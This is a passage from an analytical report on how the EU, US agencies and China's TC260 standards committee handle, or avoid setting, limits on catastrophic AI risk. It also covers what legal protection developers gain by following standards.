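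This order makes sense for ordinary technical detail. Engineers probably know more than officials about how to log a system's errors, and the European Commission values standards because they reflect the state of the art and the agreement of industry and society. A fallback also stops the standards bodies from blocking a law by refusing to work on it. But the order is wrong for a limit on catastrophic risk, because private associations would get the first chance to make a political choice and the public authority could act only after they had failed.

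The Commission's involvement wouldn't ensure democratic control either. It adopts common specifications as implementing acts, which the member states' committee can block by a qualified majority. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers but can't veto the act, although it could veto a change to the 10²⁵ figure. The EU treaties also require legislators to decide the essential elements of a law. How many deaths to risk for the benefits of AI looks like an essential element, so a company could reasonably challenge a common specification that decided this without clearer authority in the Act.

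Companies could also depart from a common specification if they showed that their own solution was at least equivalent. This is workable when the specification sets a test method. If it set a numerical limit, companies would have to show that the risk was no higher than the limit, and such estimates are uncertain.

The October 2026 proposal on standardisation would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications in general. Under the AI Act, the Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same subject. A committee's limit could then replace one that officials had set in public, and the Commission's main chance to prevent this would be to refuse to cite the standard.

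## 2023 to 2026: NIST guidance and political direction in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so there is no general legal duty on catastrophic risk for a standard to spell out. The most detailed federal guidance comes from NIST, whose director is a presidential appointee. A president can therefore tell NIST what to write, while the European Commission can only send requests to CEN and CENELEC. Two administrations have used this power since 2023, but neither has asked NIST to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

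### An agency that measures but doesn't regulate

NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, maintains the country's measurement standards and publishes technical guidance, but it can't license an AI model or fine its developer. Its AI guidance is voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires a company to follow it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. NIST, by contrast, can design an equivalent test for AI models but can't keep a model off the market if it fails.

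US policy also steers agencies away from writing their own standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). To qualify as a voluntary consensus body under OMB's Circular A-119, an organization must be open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus.

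Under the circular's 1998 revision, regulators keep their authority to determine the acceptable level of risk, but they should use consensus standards for the tests that show whether a company meets it. For AI, a private committee could write the test for uplift and an agency could set the pass mark. This division of work depends on Congress having given an agency the power to set a limit, as it did for aircraft, and no agency has that power over catastrophic AI risk.

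### Risk tolerance in the 2023 framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for a voluntary one. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risk (govern), works out where and how its system could cause harm (map), assesses those risks (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage).

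NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, a definition adapted from ISO's vocabulary. Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limits that already exist in law or in its industry. Where there are none, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself and document it. The framework doesn't explain what would make a tolerance for mass casualties reasonable.

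NIST acknowledges that in some contexts people haven't yet worked out how to specify risk tolerance, and that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable there. Catastrophic AI risk seems to be one of those contexts.

In one surprisingly strict passage, the framework says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. It doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present", so each developer chooses its own interpretation. If any chance above zero counts, few developers of the most powerful models could continue, but if a catastrophe must be likely, hardly any would ever have to stop.

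NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving a release, which they again choose themselves, and plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

### The two drafts of AI 800-1

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, led NIST to write more directly about catastrophic misuse. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. It gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely.

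On the last of those days, 26 July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-1. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all their 270-day tasks on schedule. The draft set developers seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how people might misuse a planned model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
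3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before release.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Be appropriately open about the risk.

Under the second objective, a developer decides what level of misuse risk is unacceptable and plans to stay below that threshold, delaying or changing its work if necessary. It then measures the model and compares the result with the threshold before release. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, the developer should build it only if theft can be adequately prevented.

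Koessler and colleagues propose a similar procedure, but they would have regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, while AI 800-1 leaves that decision to the developer.

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The draft put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. This made the guidance more acceptable to developers who publish their models' weights, because much of what such a model can do may already be available elsewhere. It also made risk assessments depend more on the choice of baseline, which can let a series of small increases in risk pass.

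NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-1 by December 2026. On 24 November it released a related document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. The document's number, SP 2400-801, suggests that it may replace AI 800-1 in NIST's catalogue, since NIST renumbered its report on attacks against machine learning from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102 in the same month. If so, NIST has replaced a guide to managing misuse with a narrower one on measuring uplift. That would suit a measurement agency, but it would leave less federal guidance on what a developer should do with a bad result.

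### One order revoked and another issued

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had prompted AI 800-1, five days after the second draft came out. The public could still comment on the draft until mid-March.

Revoking the order also removed its only numerical threshold for general-purpose models. The order had required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and to share the results of their safety tests. Like the EU's threshold, this one only determined which companies had extra duties.

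In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so it departed less from the previous administration's approach than Lutnick's statement suggested.

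The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July and instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework. This affects some of the framework's advice, notably on diversifying the teams that manage AI risk, but not its passages on risk tolerance or on stopping when catastrophic risks are present. The plan also calls for more safety work in some areas. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

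One result was a May 2026 NIST workshop on how to respond when AI systems cause harm or come under attack. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### A small centre and a confidential framework

In April 2026, the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become acting head. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

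The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs.

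The draft on uplift shows that CAISI has resumed publishing guidance. A reader could learn from it how to measure uplift in novices, but not how much uplift the government found in any released model.

The administration created a separate process for testing models before release. Under an order of 2 June 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to their most capable systems for up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the process is voluntary and that the government can't use it to approve or block a release.

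The administration kept the detailed framework for these reviews confidential. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of advocates urged President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a "classified threshold" in the framework. The post is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish what crossing the threshold would trigger. A secret threshold would be harder to justify than secret test tasks, because knowing the threshold would help an attacker much less.

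### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

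The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

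The accord text published in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains no risk or capability threshold. The companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the measures were already in place at the six companies.

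The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for completing an audit.

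The companies will apparently write the minimum standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". "Internal" suggests that each company will have its own standards, though the six could agree on a common text at their regular meetings. Neither the accord nor the reported deadlines give NIST a role, and Stan names nobody from NIST among the officials at the December meeting.

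NIST could still influence the companies' standards through its methods, but public comment on its uplift draft closes on 22 February 2027, three weeks after those standards are due. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The task force's 120-day term began in mid-October and ends around 12 February. The companies may therefore settle their minimum standards before the government has finished studying the risks.

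The auditors may not correct a weak standard, because their job under the accord is to assess whether controls work as intended. Suppose one company's standard requires a filter to block 90% of requests for help with biological weapons, and another's requires 99.9%. If each filter receives 10,000 such requests and performs exactly as required, the first lets through 1,000 and the second 10. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls work as intended.

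### Comments without votes

NIST's procedure is more open than the accord's, though it gives outsiders less formal power than a consensus body does. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), which covers AI research and standards, directs NIST's director to seek views from industry, universities and civil society and to allow public comment where appropriate. Anyone has 90 days to comment on the uplift draft. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) allowed 39 days for comments on the draft on attacks against machine learning.

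| | NIST guidance | Standard from an ANSI-accredited body | Company standards under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | NIST's staff, sometimes with outside experts | A committee that balances different interests | The six companies, apparently |
| Can outsiders comment? | Yes, usually on a public draft | Yes, during public review | No stated right |
| Who decides? | NIST | The committee, by vote | The companies |
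| Can an objector appeal? | Generally not | Yes | No stated right |
| Can the public read it? | Yes, for free | Usually for a price | No stated duty to publish |

A biosecurity researcher who thinks NIST's uplift test is too short can tell NIST so without joining a committee or paying a fee. But NIST can read her comment and keep the test as it is. A committee accredited by ANSI would have to try to resolve her objection and let her appeal, and if she were a member she could vote against the draft. NIST's openness does more for people with evidence to offer than for people who simply want a lower level of risk.

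The six companies wouldn't qualify as a voluntary consensus body under Circular A-119, because a group made up only of AI developers and their main chip supplier doesn't balance different interests. For safety standards, ANSI's traditional test is that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president's task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but consulting them doesn't include them in the companies' decision on a standard.

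Companies also supply some of the measurements. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark for chemical risk that it made with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as helping government agencies judge how risky a model is. Meta, which signed the accord, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may be excellent, but its origin gives NIST good reason to publish how it checked the scoring.

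*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let companies go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers and must approve most of its rule changes. A similar arrangement for AI would make a public official answerable for each standard. But the commission's authority comes from a statute, and no statute backs the accord. A more conventional route is also open, since INCITS, a US committee accredited by ANSI, has a project on the risks of the most advanced AI.

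### Does political control make the guidance more legitimate?

If deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept is a political choice, there is a good argument that a president should direct NIST, the agency that advises on it, because voters can remove a president but do not elect the agency's scientists. The Action Plan's changes to the framework fit this argument fairly well, because the administration published its instruction and people who dislike it know who is responsible.

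The White House's informal supervision of CAISI does not fit the argument well. The public learned of it only because former officials spoke anonymously. If the centre softened a finding about biological weapons, outsiders couldn't tell whether its scientists had changed their minds or someone in the White House had asked for the change. European officials who quietly steer a standards committee create the same problem.

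Critics of political control can also point to instability. The centre has had three names in three years, Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a developer that planned its work around AI 800-1 still has no final text. Some state laws reward companies for following NIST's framework, so if the White House orders an edit to the framework, it could affect a company's legal position in those states.

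The change of administration made little difference to the level of tolerable risk, however, because there was no federal limit on catastrophic risk for the new president to overturn. Biden had voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Trump has an accord with six companies. Both arrangements left each company to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. The instability has affected who tests models, what they publish and which risks get attention.

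A defender of the present policy could answer that leaving the limit to companies is itself a decision by elected officials. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. That makes the president accountable for the policy, but it only weakly authorises the limits themselves, because the accord doesn't tell the companies what their standards must achieve, and people outside the companies may never see those standards.

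A limit set by Congress, or by an agency it had authorised, would have clearer authority and be harder to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order himself on his first day in office, whereas repealing a statute normally requires votes in both houses of Congress as well as the president's signature.

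## 2024 to 2026: China's state-directed AI standards

In February 2024, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical limits on how often a chatbot may give a forbidden answer or refuse a legitimate question. Companies submit their test results when they file a public-facing AI service with the authorities. Nearly all the limits concern content, such as political speech and discrimination, and TC260 doesn't appear to have set a comparable limit on catastrophic risk.

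### A committee led by its regulator

According to SESEC (2024), three state bodies lead TC260: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Standardization Administration of China and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In a December 2024 speech, the committee's chairman, CAC deputy head Wang Jingtao, asked members for standards that would strengthen national cyber defences, support data regulation, guide the development of AI and increase China's influence abroad.

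He was speaking at a Standards Week, which TC260 holds twice a year. More than 900 experts from over 300 public and private organisations attended, and seven working groups discussed nearly a hundred projects and proposals. Companies also speak at these events. At the March 2026 plenary, speakers from Huawei and two smaller technology firms followed the officials, according to the agenda from SESEC.

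Companies do much of the drafting too. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard on generative AI, lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Twelve are universities and research laboratories, and six are state technical agencies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

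Companies therefore make up 56% of the drafters, about the same share that Corporate Europe Observatory counted for companies and consultancies in JTC 21. The Chinese list includes no consumer group, trade union or foreign company. The list doesn't show how much each organisation contributed, but it suggests that the two systems differ more in who approves the text than in who writes it.

### Mandatory, recommended and neither

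The code on a Chinese standard shows its formal status. SESEC's *who is who in CN standardization* (2025) lists the codes, which also cover local standards, companies' own standards and 74 kinds of sector standard. The main classes for AI are:

| Document | Code | Formal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | Voluntary unless a law or regulator relies on it | GB/T 45654, on generative AI services |
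| National technical report | GB/Z | Guidance | |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Not a national standard | TC260-003, on generative AI services |

A standard's formal status is a poor guide to its practical force. TC260-003 has the lowest formal status in the table, yet it sets out requirements that providers "must follow". Its force comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. SESEC explains that TC260-003 sets the standard for the security assessment required by Article 17 of those measures. A company assesses its service against the document and submits the assessment report when it files.

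The successor, GB/T 45654, is only a recommended standard but also supports filing and registration. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

### The pass marks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the full title of TC260-003, contains these limits:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
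| Each source of training data | Not specified | Reject the source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy information" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that might produce forbidden content | 1,000 questions for each method of checking | At least 90% acceptable |
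| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

SAMR and SAC issued the national standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It keeps all these figures, but only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers remain in the main text. The others moved to an appendix marked "for reference". Under TC260-003, companies were to act, for example by suspending the service, when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets companies choose the number themselves.

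The two refusal limits set the balance between blocking too much and too little. A chatbot that refused every question about China would do well on the first limit but fail the second, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". TC260 chose this balance itself, whereas European committees are expected to leave such trade-offs largely to providers. Neither document explains why the limit is 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

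Companies still have considerable influence over the result because they write the questions, and a company that wrote easy ones could pass with a worse model. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions about forbidden content, and the company should update it every month. TC260 fixes the criterion but leaves the provider to write much of the test, whereas the European draft on risk management lets the provider set the criterion.

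Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance must sign the report. A company that misses a limit must explain why, and can show that another measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to comply. Its overall result is then "partially met". TC260-003 doesn't require a model scoring 89% to stay off the market, so the authorities make the final decision.

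It's uncertain how strictly the authorities enforce all this. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, doubts that they can enforce the stricter parts of the SAMR and SAC standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Why a content limit would not work for weapons

The answers must avoid 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list includes promoting terrorism but has no separate item for helping someone build a weapon.

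TC260-003 covers catastrophic risk in a single sentence. It tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to create malware or biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test or limit to these risks. The 2025 national standard omits the sentence.

Adding weapons to the list of risks wouldn't solve the problem, because the pass marks apply to the average score across all risks. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark.

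The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse concern terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model can answer up to 15 of the sampled questions and still pass, so it could answer all 12 about terrorism.

An average makes some sense for insults or false claims, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers. For weapons, one useful answer could be enough, and an attacker can ask many times. The 90% test applies to the model's raw output, so a company can still filter out dangerous answers before users see them. But a limit on catastrophic risk would have to be based on the worst help a determined person could get from the whole service.

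### Loss of control in the Safety Governance Framework

TC260 covers these dangers in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. It released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a "toolbox" of principles and general countermeasures, which TC260 developed with input from across the AI community.

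Version 2.0 followed a year later and covers catastrophic risks much more extensively. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework warns of extremists using AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To guard against loss of control, the framework calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

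These measures don't include a threshold. A company could install a circuit breaker without knowing what test result should trigger it, or remove dangerous data without knowing how much weapons knowledge the model is allowed to retain.

Version 2.0 also introduced a system for grading risks by the AI's level of intelligence, its purpose, and the scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer call this system relatively high-level. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. By March 2026, according to SESEC, the working group's agenda included a draft for comment on grading the security of AI applications. A future Chinese threshold could well come from this work, because grading will eventually require deciding what separates one grade from the next.

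Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website, TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with specialist agencies, research institutes and companies. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed human control. One of the five governance principles now includes preventing loss of control, and the appendices cover risk grading and AI agents. Official accounts of the new version say safeguards should match the grade of risk but mention no numerical limit for catastrophic risk.

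The framework may still affect companies before it becomes a standard. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow even though it isn't mandatory.

TC260 has fewer reasons than ISO to avoid setting a numerical limit. It serves one country, so it doesn't have to reconcile different national values, and the state has given it a mandate. It still hasn't set a catastrophic-risk limit, which suggests that a mandate isn't enough. Measurement is probably part of the problem, since it is much easier to count a model's forbidden answers than to measure how much it helps someone build a weapon. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told state media that China urgently needed regular professional testing of AI safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*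 (2026). Political priorities probably matter too, since Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

### TC260 and the consensus bodies

| | TC260 | ISO and CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final word? | State agencies issue national standards, and TC260 issues its own technical documents | National members vote, and the European Commission decides whether to cite a harmonised standard |
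| Can outsiders see drafts? | Yes, TC260 has posted drafts online for comment | Yes, at the public enquiry, sometimes for a price |
| What does the final text cost? | Often nothing | ISO charges, while EU law requires free access to harmonised standards |
| How long does it take? | Under five months from public draft to final text for TC260-003, and about 11 months for its successor | More than three years from the Commission's first AI request to the first citation |
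| How can people dissent? | They can comment on drafts, and participants can argue in working groups | National members can vote against a draft and appeal |

The speed comparison somewhat favours TC260, because its times start when a draft was ready. But TC260 still moved quickly. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) appeared on 11 October 2023, three months after the Interim Measures, and the final text followed in February 2024.

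China's standards also aren't always freely available as soon as they are issued. SAMR and SAC's standard on generative AI went online two months after its issue. When CSET translated the draft of their related standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, it hadn't found a public copy of the final version, which China had issued in April 2025.

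### The case for and against state direction

The best argument for the Chinese model is that a public authority is clearly responsible. If the 90% pass mark is too low, the agencies that issued it can't blame a private association. The state makes the choice itself, so lawyers don't have to ask, as they do in Europe, whether a committee's choice amounts to an unlawful transfer of power. Critics can also usually read the limit for free and work out what it permits.

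Quick revision is also an advantage. TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years, each time in response to new capabilities. A limit on dangerous capabilities might need changing just as often. But with frequent revisions, companies must keep adapting and critics get less time to find mistakes.

The main argument against the model is that people can't hold the responsible officials to account, even when they know who those officials are. Scharpf's test requires officeholders who answer to voters as well as good results, and Chinese voters can't remove the party that directs the CAC. A biosecurity researcher could comment on a weak draft, but her comment would go to a committee chaired by the regulator whose work she was criticising. Companies have some say through their seats in the working groups.

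State direction also mixes safety with political control. If a Chinese model scores 95% on the content test, an outsider can't tell whether the other 5% of its answers praised terrorists or criticised the government. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, makes the two aims harder to separate. A requirement for human control is similarly ambiguous because, as Sheehan and Singer note, the party also fears AI escaping party control.

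Other governments also put political aims into AI guidance, as the White House did in its instructions to NIST. But NIST's framework isn't used to decide whether a chatbot may be offered to the public. When the body that judges dangerous capabilities also polices political speech, people have good reason to doubt its findings on both.

A Chinese limit on weapons risk would also affect people in other countries, because Chinese developers release many powerful models that anyone can download. Those people would know which government had set the limit but would have no vote and no seat on the committee.

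## 2024 to 2026: what following a standard protects an AI developer from

China's standard on generative AI is formally only a recommendation, but companies follow it because the authorities want to see their test results. In Europe and the United States, following a standard usually gives developers legal protection. They may become harder to fine or sue, or be allowed to skip an outside inspection. The greater the protection, the more a voluntary standard determines where developers set their risk thresholds. If a standard allows an uplift of five percentage points and fully protects everyone who meets it, a developer gains no extra protection by paying for safeguards that reduce uplift to two.

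The weakest protections only make it easier for a developer to prove compliance to a regulator. Safe harbours are stronger legal protections that shield a company from some liability or penalty if it follows a named standard or practice. Most AI safe harbours that legislators have passed protect developers from action by regulators, but not from claims by people a model harms.

### When the AI Act presumes compliance

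The AI Act's presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, so a company that follows a draft has useful evidence of compliance but no presumption. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, which for EN 18286 is quality management.

A standard can still give developers a presumption of conformity after it becomes outdated. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, a law firm's copy of the relevant article, includes a recital that harmonised standards should reflect the state of the art. If a standard no longer does, the presumption normally continues until the Commission changes or withdraws its citation of the standard. This could matter for tests of dangerous capabilities, which may become outdated within months.

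Authorities can rebut the presumption. A British product regulation from 2016, *Presumption of conformity*, states this explicitly, while the AI Act implies it through the powers it gives regulators. An authority can show that the company didn't follow the standard, or that the system breaks the law even though the company followed it. In the second case, the authority reports whether shortcomings in the standard were the cause.

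Bisconti and Galisai write that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply. An authority that doubts a claimed error rate can rerun the test, but a company's own limit on catastrophic risk is harder to challenge. The authority would have to show that the limit was unacceptable when neither the law nor the standard gave a number.

The bodies that inspect AI systems can benefit from following standards too. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, an inspection body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed fit for the work. Standards committees can therefore influence both the rules and the choice of who checks compliance.

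A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, before or after the Commission cites it. The objector sends the Commission a detailed explanation of why the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law it supports. The Commission consults member states or experts before it decides. In 2015, after a German objection, it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see. Manufacturers could still follow that clause, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity.

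The objection procedure works best when the law has a clear aim, such as letting drivers see people near the machine. A government that thought an AI standard accepted too many deaths would have to argue that the standard fell short of what the law means by "acceptable". Charities and citizens can't lodge an objection themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

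A company that uses no harmonised standard must do more to show that it complies. The provider of a high-risk system must describe in its technical file how it meets each requirement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk follows neither the code of practice nor a standard, it must show the Commission that its alternative is adequate. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) credits standards with reducing legal uncertainty, which probably matters most to companies that can't afford a team of lawyers.

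### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving negligence, whereas the AI Act provides no compensation. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including software used over the internet.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a claimant shows that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes a defect. If the manufacturer complied, the court takes that into account but doesn't presume that the product was safe.

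A manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. Companies can choose whether to follow a voluntary standard, so following one shouldn't be enough for this defence. It wasn't enough under Irish sales law in *James Elliott* either.

The records a developer keeps to follow a standard can even help the claimant. A process standard requires the company to write down its tests, limits and reasons, and courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The claimant's lawyer could then learn that the developer knew how dangerous its model was and why it went ahead.

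### The tugboats without radios

Under an older rule in American courts, a company can be held responsible for harm even if it did what everyone else in its industry does. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. A working radio would have brought them a storm warning, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible. He reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

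Following an industry custom or a published standard is therefore evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find that it wasn't. In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand suggested a way to decide. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

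One test compares the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it removes. A committee's limit doesn't settle that comparison, because a company could meet the limit and still omit a cheap safeguard.

### What the state laws grant

State legislators have attached different rewards to AI standards.

| Law | Role of standards | What following them protects against | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
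| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 formed part of a defence | Action by the attorney general over discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas's AI law (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile, or a similar framework, forms part of a defence for companies that find their own violations | Penalties sought by the attorney general | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers publish how they use standards | Nothing | In force |
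| New York's RAISE Act (2025, later amended) | Developers publish how they use standards | Nothing | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 (proposed in 2025) | Private bodies certify models under plans approved by the state | Claims for injury or property damage | Proposal |

Colorado came closest to making a management standard part of the ordinary duty of care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new statute on 14 May 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, legislators dropped the mandatory risk-management programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that they also removed the duty of reasonable care and the defences. Removing both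 makes sense, because a company has less need for a safe harbour when it no longer owes the duty.

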